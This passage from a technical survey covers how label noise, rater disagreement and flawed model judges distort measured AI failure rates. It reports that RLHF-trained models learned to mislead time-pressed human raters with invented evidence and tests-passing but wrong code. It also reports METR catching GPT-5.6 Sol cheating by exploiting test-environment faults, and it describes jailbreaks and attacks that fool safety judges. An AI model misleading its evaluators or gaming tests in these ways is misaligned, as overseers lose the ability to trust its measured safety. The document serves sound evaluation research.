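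Einbinder and colleagues are too reassuring for safety work when they conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. They say that mislabelling rare cases as common ones is "not uncommon" in medicine, where annotators may label an abnormal case as normal. A labeller that misses rare failures makes the same kind of error. They also prove that for any label noise there is some score function for which coverage falls. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) derives coverage bounds without any assumption about the noise, and these allow for coverage above or below the target.

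With a known noise rate, the evaluator can correct the threshold. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this for people who randomise their data before sharing it. Suppose that with probability β the recorded label is a random draw from all the possible labels. Let C be the coverage of true labels at some threshold, and R the average share of all possible labels that the sets contain. The recorded coverage is then

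(1 − β)C + βR.

The evaluator can compute R from the prediction sets without labels and then solve for C. With β = 0.1, ten classes and an average of two labels per set, a recorded coverage of 90% means a true coverage of 97.8%, so the evaluator can lower the threshold.

In that setting, the system's designer chooses β, but an evaluator of human or model labels has to estimate it. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) also takes the noise level as given, and assumes that errors depend only on the true label, not the input. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies thresholds that change as data arrive. It finds that uniform label flips move the actual error rate away from its target, and its correction also requires a known flip rate.

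### Holding the recorded risk at 1%

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to other losses. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses it to limit the share of false claims in answers about images. For each candidate threshold, the evaluator averages the recorded loss over the n calibration responses and adds a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) at confidence 1 − δ. The evaluator then picks the least strict threshold at which the total stays within the limit. This margin is larger than necessary when failures are rare. Establishing a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 outputs with no recorded failures using Hoeffding's inequality, but only 299 using the Clopper-Pearson bound.

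Suppose a developer uses such a rule to decide which chatbot answers can be sent without review, and the rule holds the recorded failure rate among those answers at 1%. If the labeller has s = 0.7 and no false alarms, the true failure rate can be 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%. In 100,000 released answers, the labeller would mark 1,000 failures and miss 429.

Here s must be the sensitivity among the released answers, which can be lower than among all answers. Suppose the labeller would mark 700 of 1,000 failures and miss the other 300. If the release rule blocks 80% of the failures the labeller would mark but only 40% of those it would miss, 140 of the first kind and 180 of the second get through. The sensitivity among released answers is then 44%, and a recorded failure rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2.3%. This can easily happen if the release rule and the labeller rely on similar cues,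 and it gets worse when a developer optimises a system against its judge.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier results to risk control. Its theory and experiments suggest that the true risk stays within the limit whenever the noise is "dispersive and increases variability". When failures are rare, missed failures make the labels less variable than the truth. For example, if the true rate is 1% and the labeller records 0.7%, a larger share of the labels are "no failure". False alarms make the labels more variable and the rule stricter. If the labeller has s = 0.7 and f = 0.5%, the same recorded limit of 1% would hold the true rate to about 0.7%.

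### Conformal guarantees for model judges

Several recent methods use conformal calibration to decide when to trust a model judge. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for a judge that picks the better of two responses and abstains when too uncertain. To test the effect of noisy human preferences, its experiments flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels clean. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the true error rate stayed below the 10% limit at every noise level and fell as the noise grew. At 20% noise, many of the judges abstained on almost every comparison.

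The recorded-rate formula predicts this. With 20% random flips, even a perfect judge disagrees with 20% of the calibration labels, so a rule that allows 10% should accept almost nothing. *SCOPE* concludes that the method "does not silently violate the risk constraint under realistic label imperfection", but uniform flips are the easiest case. If the human raters and the judge both favour longer responses, they will often make the same mistakes. A judge that is wrong on 10% of the comparisons it accepts would have a recorded error rate of only 5% if the raters shared half of those errors and made no others. The threshold would then be too lenient, and the calibration data would not show it.

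*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge that decides whether an answer is correct. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and it abstains if it is still uncertain. The guarantee limits the judge's error rate only on the answers it evaluates. The paper describes sending the rest to human review, but according to a footnote, the experiments exclude them. The calibration treats human labels as the truth, so if the humans and the judge accept the same wrong answers, the guarantee limits how often the judge disagrees with the humans, not how often it is wrong.

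## Human raters: mistakes told apart from disagreement about the criterion

Most of the guarantees described so far treat careful human labels as the truth. Human raters often disagree, though, and what a disagreement means for a failure rate depends on its cause. Suppose two people read a chatbot's answer about how much paracetamol to give a child, and only one of them marks it as harmful. There are at least three possible explanations:

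- One rater made a mistake. The rater who approved the answer overlooked that it gives the adult dose, and would change the label if someone pointed this out.
- The raters read the criterion differently. One thinks that "harmful medical advice" includes any dose without a warning to ask a doctor, while the other thinks it includes only wrong doses. Neither would change the label after a long discussion.
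- Both raters think that either label would be reasonable, but the form makes them choose one. One picks "harmful" to be safe, and the other gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt.

The sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f describe mistakes, so they are defined only if every output either is a failure or isn't. If the raters interpret the criterion differently, the true failure rate θ has no definite value until somebody chooses an interpretation.

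*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two reasons a task may lack a single correct answer. A task is *ambiguous* if it leaves out context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and *vague* if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". An evaluator can often reduce ambiguity by showing raters the whole conversation. Reducing vagueness takes a better definition, and whoever writes it also decides some of the disputed cases.

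### How a rater arrives at a label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, combine the three explanations in one model. They call the set of all labels that a rater considers reasonable for an output a *response set*. On a yes-or-no form there are three possible response sets: only "harmful", only "acceptable", or both. A label then comes about in three steps:

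1. The rater has a *stable response set*, which is the one the rater would give consistently when working carefully.
2. Through inattention, the rater may end up with a different set.
3. If the form allows only one answer, the rater picks one label from that set.

For a given output, let r be the list of the shares of raters who hold each stable response set. The table E contains the probabilities that a rater with one stable set ends up with another, and the table F contains the probabilities of picking each label from each set. The shares of raters who tick each label are then

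O = F(E r).

Suppose that, after careful thought, 25% of raters would accept only "harmful" for an answer, 40% would accept only "acceptable", and 35% would accept either. So r = (0.25, 0.40, 0.35), and 60% of raters consider "harmful" a reasonable label. Each rater has a 10% chance of a slip, split evenly between the two other sets, which changes the shares to (0.2625, 0.39, 0.3475). Raters who would accept either label pick "harmful" one time in five. The share who tick "harmful" is

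0.2625 + 0.2 × 0.3475 = 0.332.

About a third of the raters tick "harmful", although 60% consider that label reasonable. The slips contribute very little to this gap, since without them the share ticking "harmful" would be 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 32%.

An evaluator who sees only the ticks can't recover the 60%, even if raters make no mistakes. If 32% tick "harmful", it could be that 32% accept only that label and nobody would accept both, or that 25% accept only that label and another 35% would accept either. Asking more raters makes the 32% more precise but doesn't distinguish these cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, an evaluator can recover the stable response sets from forced answers only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that the form has a separate answer for every response set. On a yes-or-no form, an evaluator can achieve this by adding "maybe" and telling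 raters to choose it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

The model assumes that all raters are equally likely to slip on a given output and that they choose between two reasonable labels in the same way. Neither assumption is realistic. For example, a paediatric nurse is less likely than a student to overlook a wrong dose. But allowing raters to differ would add more unknowns, so it would not make the response sets easier to recover.

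### Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to study how developers choose a model judge. Developers usually collect several human ratings for each output, take the most common one as the "gold label", and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the newest version of their paper, tests this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller.

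The early version's figure of 34% came from a single case study on toxic comments. The study used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and treated each comment as if an AI system had written it. The raters' answers fall into three groups: "very toxic", "toxic", and "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody had asked these raters for response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues introduced β, the probability that someone who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If 30 of 100 raters called a comment toxic and β is 0.3, another 21 of the remaining 70 would have accepted that label, making 51 in total.

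The study then counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept the label, and measured how often each judge led to the same decision. The five judges were Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large. Selecting a judge by its agreement with the most common human answer always gave Claude Sonnet 3.5, because β does not affect the forced answers. The table compares Claude Sonnet 3.5's share of matching decisions with Mistral Small's.

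| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, the conventional choice made about 34% fewer matching decisions than the best judge (0.55 against 0.84). Up to β = 0.2, it was the best of the five judges. So the result depends on β, which nobody had measured in people. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and how a language model fills in a form is weak evidence of how a person would.

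Even a small β matters when estimating a failure rate. In the same data, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments, though the ratings stayed the same. If that share were a system's failure rate, an evaluator who believed β was 0 would report half the rate that someone who believed it was 0.05 would.

How much mistakes and forced answers matter also depends on what the ratings are used for. Guerdan and colleagues simulated raters and found that their mistakes had a fairly small effect on which judge came out best, since the same mistakes count against every judge. The mistakes had a large effect on estimates of how common a property was, especially when they leaned towards or away from the label for that property. A developer can therefore pick the right judge using careless raters and still get a badly wrong failure rate from the same raters.

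### Convincing wrong answers and raters with little time

Raters' error rate depends partly on the outputs they judge, and training can change it. An evaluator therefore cannot simply measure the rate once and allow for it, as they could if mistakes were random slips. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements. If people tend to approve certain kinds of wrong answer, the language model can raise its score by writing more of them.

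Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters through the freelance site Upwork, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The reference labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

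In the other experiment, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. The reference label was whether the program passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average. For each task, the raters checked the model's outputs for 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

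The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model built from human ratings of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
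|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column of the table is what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. They count approving a wrong output as a positive, so their false positives are missed failures. The raters' sensitivity s therefore fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward and from 53% to 30% with the general one. Wen and colleagues calculate these rates only from questions that both versions got wrong, which makes the comparison fair. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

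RLHF barely improved the models' actual performance, but an auditor who relied on these raters would have recorded a fall of 6 to 14 percentage points in the models' failure rate. In the programming experiment, the raters' approval rate and error rate rose by almost the same amount. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the additional errors must have been approvals of wrong programs.

According to Wen and colleagues, the trained question-answering models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle errors about cause and effect. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some programs passed every test a rater wrote but failed the full set of tests.

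Most of these are probably mistakes that the raters would have retracted with more time. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, and the raters had three minutes, so many must have relied on the model's own argument. Reviewers of long AI outputs often can't read everything either, but the results may not apply to those who can.

The programming experiment is also weaker evidence about human feedback than it appears from its numbers, because the model never received feedback from people. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set. They chose this reward because the raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. Its correlation with the raters' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

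These 2024 experiments show that the same people, with the same instructions and time limit, can become much worse at finding failures when developers train the target system for approval. The best models today are far more capable than the two 7-billion-parameter models tested. They make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The experiments don't measure how far those two effects offset each other, so an auditor of a 2026 model should not use the sensitivities measured in them.

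### Combining several raters

Evaluators often try to reduce mistakes by having several people label each output. Suppose each of three raters catches 70% of failures and wrongly marks 5% of acceptable outputs as failures, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows s and f when the evaluator uses one rater, follows the majority, or counts an output as a failure if any rater marks it.

| Rule | Sensitivity s | False-alarm rate f |
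|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.7% |
| Any of three | 97% | 14% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single rater. The any-rater rule misses very few failures, but it raises the minimum recorded failure rate from 5% to 14%.

These gains depend on the raters making errors independently. If the same convincing argument misleads all three raters, they miss the same 30% of failures, and s stays at 70% under every rule. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that RLHF can produce such arguments.

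A majority vote can remove raters' mistakes, but it can also hide their disagreement about the criterion. Suppose 30% of raters mark every dose given without a warning as harmful, because that is how they understand harmful medical advice. With enough raters, the majority will almost always overrule them. This removes an error if they have misread a clear rule. But if the rule leaves the question open, the vote settles what counts as a failure, and the minority view drops out of the failure rate even though nobody decided that it should.

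An evaluator can't tell from the labels alone which of these has happened, but can ask the rater to take a second, slower look. A rater who then changes the label probably made a mistake the first time, while one who keeps it and explains that the answer contains no warning is applying a different reading of the criterion. This check misses some mistakes, because a rater who doesn't know the right dose for a child can think about the answer for an hour and still approve it. To catch factual errors, raters need the relevant knowledge as well as more time.

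### One set of scores and six failure rates

Disagreement about the criterion can change a failure rate by a factor of ten even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose ten raters each score 1,000 chatbot answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and each rater would stand by all their scores.

| Answers | Scores from the ten raters | Raters who give 3 or more | Raters who give 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
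| 850 | all 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | nine 1s or 2s, one 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | three 2s, six 3s, one 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 30 | one 1, one 2, four 3s, three 4s, one 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | one 3, four 4s, five 5s | 10 | 9 |

The evaluator has to decide which scores count as harmful and how to combine the raters' judgments. Under *majority vote*, an answer counts as a failure if more than half of the raters consider it harmful. Under the *any-rater* rule, one such rater is enough. The *share-of-raters* rule takes the proportion of raters who consider each answer harmful and averages these proportions across answers.

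| Rule | Harmful means 3 or more | Harmful means 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Any rater | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Share of raters | 8.1% | 2.7% |

With majority vote, moving the threshold from 3 to 4 reduces the failure rate from 10% to 1%. If the 1,000 answers are a random sample, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bounds are 11.7% and 1.7%. Both are valid, but they bound different quantities, so a larger sample would not close the gap between them.

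One might hope to close the gap with a correction for labelling errors, which solves the recorded-rate formula for θ. But such a correction needs values for s and f, and the evaluator can only measure those after deciding what a failure is. Suppose the evaluator takes the majority vote with threshold 4 as the truth. Labels based on threshold 3 then catch all 10 failures and wrongly mark 90 of the 990 other answers, so s = 1 and f = 9.1%. Solving the formula turns the recorded 10% into

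(0.10 − 0.091)/(1 − 0.091) = 0.01.

If the evaluator takes threshold 3 as the truth instead, labels based on threshold 4 catch only 10 of the 100 failures and raise no false alarms. With s = 0.1 and f = 0, the correction turns the recorded 1% into 0.01/0.1, or 10%. In both cases, the correction returns exactly the rate for the threshold that the evaluator took as the truth. Statistical methods that combine a few human labels with many labels from a model judge have the same limitation, because they take the human labels as the truth.

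Each rule for combining raters' labels suits a different purpose. Majority vote is the least sensitive to occasional slips, and it makes sense if the question is what most people would consider harmful. It is a poor choice if only a few raters can recognise the harm, such as a slur known only to speakers of one dialect.

The any-rater rule would catch the slur, but its result depends on the number of raters. If each rater has a 1% chance of marking a harmless answer by accident, ten raters will mark 9.6% of harmless answers at least once, and a hundred raters will mark 63%. A failure rate under this rule means little unless the evaluator also states the number of raters.

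The share-of-raters figure is the probability that a randomly chosen rater considers a randomly chosen answer harmful. It needs the fewest ratings of the three, since one per answer is enough if the evaluator assigns raters at random. But a figure of 2.7% could mean that everyone objects to 27 answers in 1,000 or that one rater in ten objects to each of 270, and a company would respond very differently to the two. A single rating is also a poor guide to the majority's view of a particular answer. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, decisions based on a single rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of the items.

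Guerdan and colleagues describe such rules with a cut-off τ, the share of raters who must accept a label before it applies. Majority vote sets τ at about one half, and the any-rater rule sets it as low as possible. They call the choice of τ "a policy determination". What counts as a failure also depends on who the raters represent, which in the paper's examples could be all users in a region, women over 45 or licensed radiologists. If the same ten people label every answer, the confidence level accounts for chance in the sampling of answers but not in the selection of those ten people.

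### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

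In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the task in the intended way, but exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of runs judged to be cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
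|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Leaving out the cheating runs gives an estimate well above the top of the confidence interval calculated by counting them as failures. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation under one way of handling those runs, but not for the difference between two ways.

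A failure rate also depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its failure rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 30/80 or 37.5% if the cheating runs are left out, and 30% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon changes much more because it depends on the longest tasks, which have few results. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting interval was very wide.

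METR writes that the result depends on the "detection and treatment of cheating attempts". A reviewer who overlooks a hidden shortcut makes a mistake in detection, recording a success where METR's rule would have counted a failure, and would presumably correct it on seeing the evidence. Treatment is a choice of criterion, so two reviewers can disagree about it even if they agree about every detail of a run.

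How to count a run in which the model cheats depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a company that wants to leave the model to work unsupervised, the run is a failure because the model broke the rules. METR mainly wanted to know how capable the model was, and for that purpose every option has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out avoids both problems but changes the mix of tasks. If the model cheats more often on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set.

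METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

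### Choosing the criterion in advance

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by writing down the criterion before they look at any results. A developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of answers would get a score of 4 or higher from more than half of a named group of raters, instead of claiming that fewer than 2% of answers are harmful. Other people can then check the claim, and the developer can't raise the threshold from 3 to 4 after seeing that this lowers the measured rate of harmful answers from 10% to 1%.

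An evaluator can also report the results under several definitions. For six upper bounds, one per definition, to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can divide the tolerated error of 5% among them, as in the earlier example with 20 candidate prompts. If none of 3,000 outputs has a recorded failure under any definition, each bound then rises only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

The evaluator can also use a single upper bound for the broadest definition of failure. In the example above, the broadest of the six rules is that a 3 from one rater is enough for an answer to fail. Any answer that fails under another rule also fails under this one, so its upper bound, which would be about 17%, covers all six. That bound is safe but of little use to someone who wants to know whether severe failures are below 2%.

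These are good reasons to fix the criterion in advance, and they show that a guarantee can be meaningful even when people dispute its criterion. But a precise guarantee can still use the wrong criterion. If a developer defines harm as a score of 4 or more, and parents worry about answers that most raters score 3, a bound of 1.7% is correct but doesn't cover the answers that worry the parents. Developers also have an interest in choosing a definition that their system can meet, and a guarantee can be mathematically valid even if they do.

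Raters can also interpret the same written rule differently. "Give a 4 if the answer could cause serious injury" doesn't specify how likely the injury has to be, or whether it matters that the user would have found the same advice elsewhere. The evaluator can clarify the rule, but new outputs will keep raising questions that it doesn't cover.

METR had done most of what this approach recommends. Its standard method already counted cheating as failure before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also published the results under two other treatments. Readers of the post can see what each figure means. The rule fixed in advance gave 11.3 hours, but METR did not accept that as a robust measurement of what the model could do.

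## How accurate classifiers, software tests and model judges are

A tight bound on a failure rate can need tens of thousands of labels, and careful human review is too slow to supply them. Most published failure rates therefore rely on software labels, which come from a safety classifier or model judge that reads each answer, or from tests run on each program. Researchers estimate how often these labels are wrong by comparing them with human reference labels on an audit sample. The results range from near-human agreement to little better than guessing, partly because of how researchers picked the outputs to audit.

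### Model judges checked against people

One of the best results comes from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer matched a written summary of the unsafe answer that the question was meant to elicit. On 100 examples, it agreed with one human annotator 96% of the time and with the other 95%, almost as often as the two annotators agreed with each other (97%).

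The task was narrow because the judge had the expected answer. The audit also covers few non-failures. Agreement of 95% gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 only if about half the examples fall in each class, so roughly 50 were non-failures. If all five disagreements were false alarms, the false-alarm rate f would be about 10%, far too high to support a claim about rare failures.

Four other audits report enough detail to work out both kinds of error:

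- *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies AI agents that keep a memory of past conversations. A human annotator checked the labels that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave to 855 responses.
- *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defence for models that process audio. Annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's label or knowing which model had produced them.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, a failure is an incorrect answer. Two of the paper's authors rated the answers with the official solution and the relevant legal documents at hand.
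- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how references to time and the choice of language affect safety. Two safety experts labelled 270 responses.

| Audit | Failures missed | False alarms | True failure rate in the sample | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 1% | 17% | 21% | 34% |
| *SARSteer* | 2% | 14% | 37% | 45% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 3% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
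| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% | 72% | 66% |

The judges in the top three rows missed very few failures but raised many false alarms. In *SARSteer*, the judge flagged some harmless responses because they mentioned a dangerous topic. The legal judge tended to reject answers that were right but incomplete, which may reflect a stricter reading of the criterion rather than a mistake.

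*SARSteer* concludes that its recorded rates are upper bounds on the true failure rates. This holds for any system that fails less than about 89% of the time, according to the formula for θ*, the failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* draws the opposite conclusion and calls its failure rates conservative lower bounds. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% (26 responses) and a false positive rate of 3.7% (10 responses), but it divides both counts by all 270 responses. Dividing the false negatives by the number of failures and the false positives by the number of non-failures gives about 13% for each, which puts θ* near 50%. The recorded rate is therefore too low for the systems in this study, because most of their responses were harmful. For a system that failed 5% of the time, the same judge would record a failure rate of about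 17%.

Dedicated classifiers are not clearly better or worse than model judges. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model judge with TweetHate, a hate-speech classifier, on the same human labels, and both were right 86.6% of the time. The judge found 92% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it marked as hateful really were (its *precision*). TweetHate had a precision of 89% but, going by its reported scores, found only about 84% of the hateful texts. The true failure rate times the share of failures found equals the recorded rate times the precision, because both give the share of outputs correctly marked as failures. The recorded rate is therefore 12% too high with the judge and 6% too low with TweetHate, although their accuracy is identical.

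A model judge's errors also depend on its prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, used four commercial models as judges. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the reverse. With one prompt, Fanar missed about twenty violations for each false alarm, but adding a few worked examples reduced this to about five.

Sometimes a judge returns no label. One judge in *UDHRBench* had a built-in safety filter that often stopped it from assessing the cases that violated human rights. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and such a filter blocks labels for 40 of the failures and 9 of the other 900 outputs. Even if every remaining label is right, the recorded failure rate is 6.3% if the evaluator drops the blocked outputs and 6.0% if the evaluator counts them as harmless. Counting them as failures gives 10.9% and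 is the safe choice for an upper bound. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, 5% of the 6,920 labels were empty, and the analysis counted them as "false", meaning no match with the unsafe answer.

### The same content in a different style

A judge should give the same label to a harmful answer whether it is a list or a story. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with four openly available safety judges. They took 100 responses from a public dataset, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful, and had another language model rewrite each one in three styles. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

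Bullet points made little difference, and a formal news style doubled the share of failures that the HarmBench judge missed, from 12% to 24%. The story style had the largest effect:

| Judge | Failures missed, original | Failures missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
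| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

For a system that fails 5% of the time, the HarmBench judge would label about 25% of answers as failures in the original style and 17% in the story style. If the system began to answer in a more narrative tone, its measured failure rate would therefore fall by about a third with no change in safety.

These figures come from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, so each response counts for two percentage points. WildGuard missed one harmful response in the original style, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its miss rate extends to about 11%. HarmBench's rise from 6 missed responses to 18 is harder to attribute to chance, because the judge evaluated the same content both times.

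An attacker can also deliberately deceive a model judge. Eiras and colleagues found attacks that made some judges label every harmful response as safe.

### Near-chance accuracy on the outputs of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic study of safety judges. It covers *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which for a developer is a failure rate under attack. It is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets at least one output that a judge flags.

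The study used five common attack methods to try to get four open models, from the small Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, to comply with 100 harmful requests. People scored 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so bomb-making instructions counted as harmful even if they would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside labellers to do the rest. They checked 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

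They then compared these labels with four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LLaMA Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge. They selected 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%. On outputs from requests without any attack, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Eiras and colleagues had measured 83% accuracy for the same judge.

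A different threshold would not have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50%. Errors in the human labels can't explain this poor performance either. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still have matched about 95% of them.

The study also multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, which sharply lowered the rates for several methods. In its example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest adjusted rate. That attack samples up to 10,000 outputs per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

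Multiplying the recorded failure rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but does not add back missed failures. The result is sθ, where θ is the true failure rate and s is the share of failures the judge catches, so it is below θ unless the judge catches every failure. The adjustment is also only approximate for attack success rates, because a request with several flagged outputs is more likely to have at least one real success than a request with one. The adjusted rate can show that a paper overstated an attack's success rate, but it does not give a developer an upper bound on how often a model fails.

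### The outputs that nobody checked

The researchers first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, on every output, and people labelled only outputs it had flagged as harmful. The 6,642 labelled outputs were therefore not a random sample of what the attacks produced. According to the paper, most attack attempts end in a refusal or nonsense, so labelling the unflagged outputs would have used up the budget on obvious cases.

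Of the labelled outputs, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts must be right, because the paper also reports that outputs became rarer as the harmfulness score rose. StrongREJECT's precision on these outputs was therefore 22%. We don't know how many failures it missed, because nobody looked at the outputs it had passed.

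Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Suppose a hospital does a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious. Every cancer the biopsies confirm is then one the scan found, so the scan's sensitivity appears to be 100%. The healthy people in the data all had suspicious scans, so its specificity appears to be zero.

The bias also affects the four judges that did not do the screening. Here is an invented example in which an attack produces 10,000 outputs, 300 of them harmful. The screening judge flags 200 of the harmful outputs and 700 of the harmless ones, which gives the same precision of 22%. A second judge tends to be fooled by the same outputs:

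| | Flagged by the screen and checked by people | Passed by the screen and unchecked | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs that the second judge marks | 160 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 190 of 300 |
| Harmless outputs that the second judge marks | 420 of 700 | 90 of 9,000 | 510 of 9,700 |

On the checked outputs, the second judge has s = 80% and f = 60%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60%, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. On all outputs, s is 63% and f is about 5%, so its balanced accuracy is 79%. The audit makes the judge look much worse at recognising harmless outputs than it is, because the only harmless outputs in the sample are ones that another judge had wrongly flagged. It also makes the judge look better at finding harmful outputs than it is.

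*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that safety judges can barely tell successful attacks from false alarms among outputs that one judge has already flagged. This matters to readers of jailbreak papers because those papers are full of such outputs. But this sample can't support the paper's broader claim that judges in adversarial settings "perform close to random chance".

The paper also recommends a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. The researchers chose these requests because the judges had done well on them, so some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. A system's failure rate on these 41 requests may also differ from its rate on the full 100.

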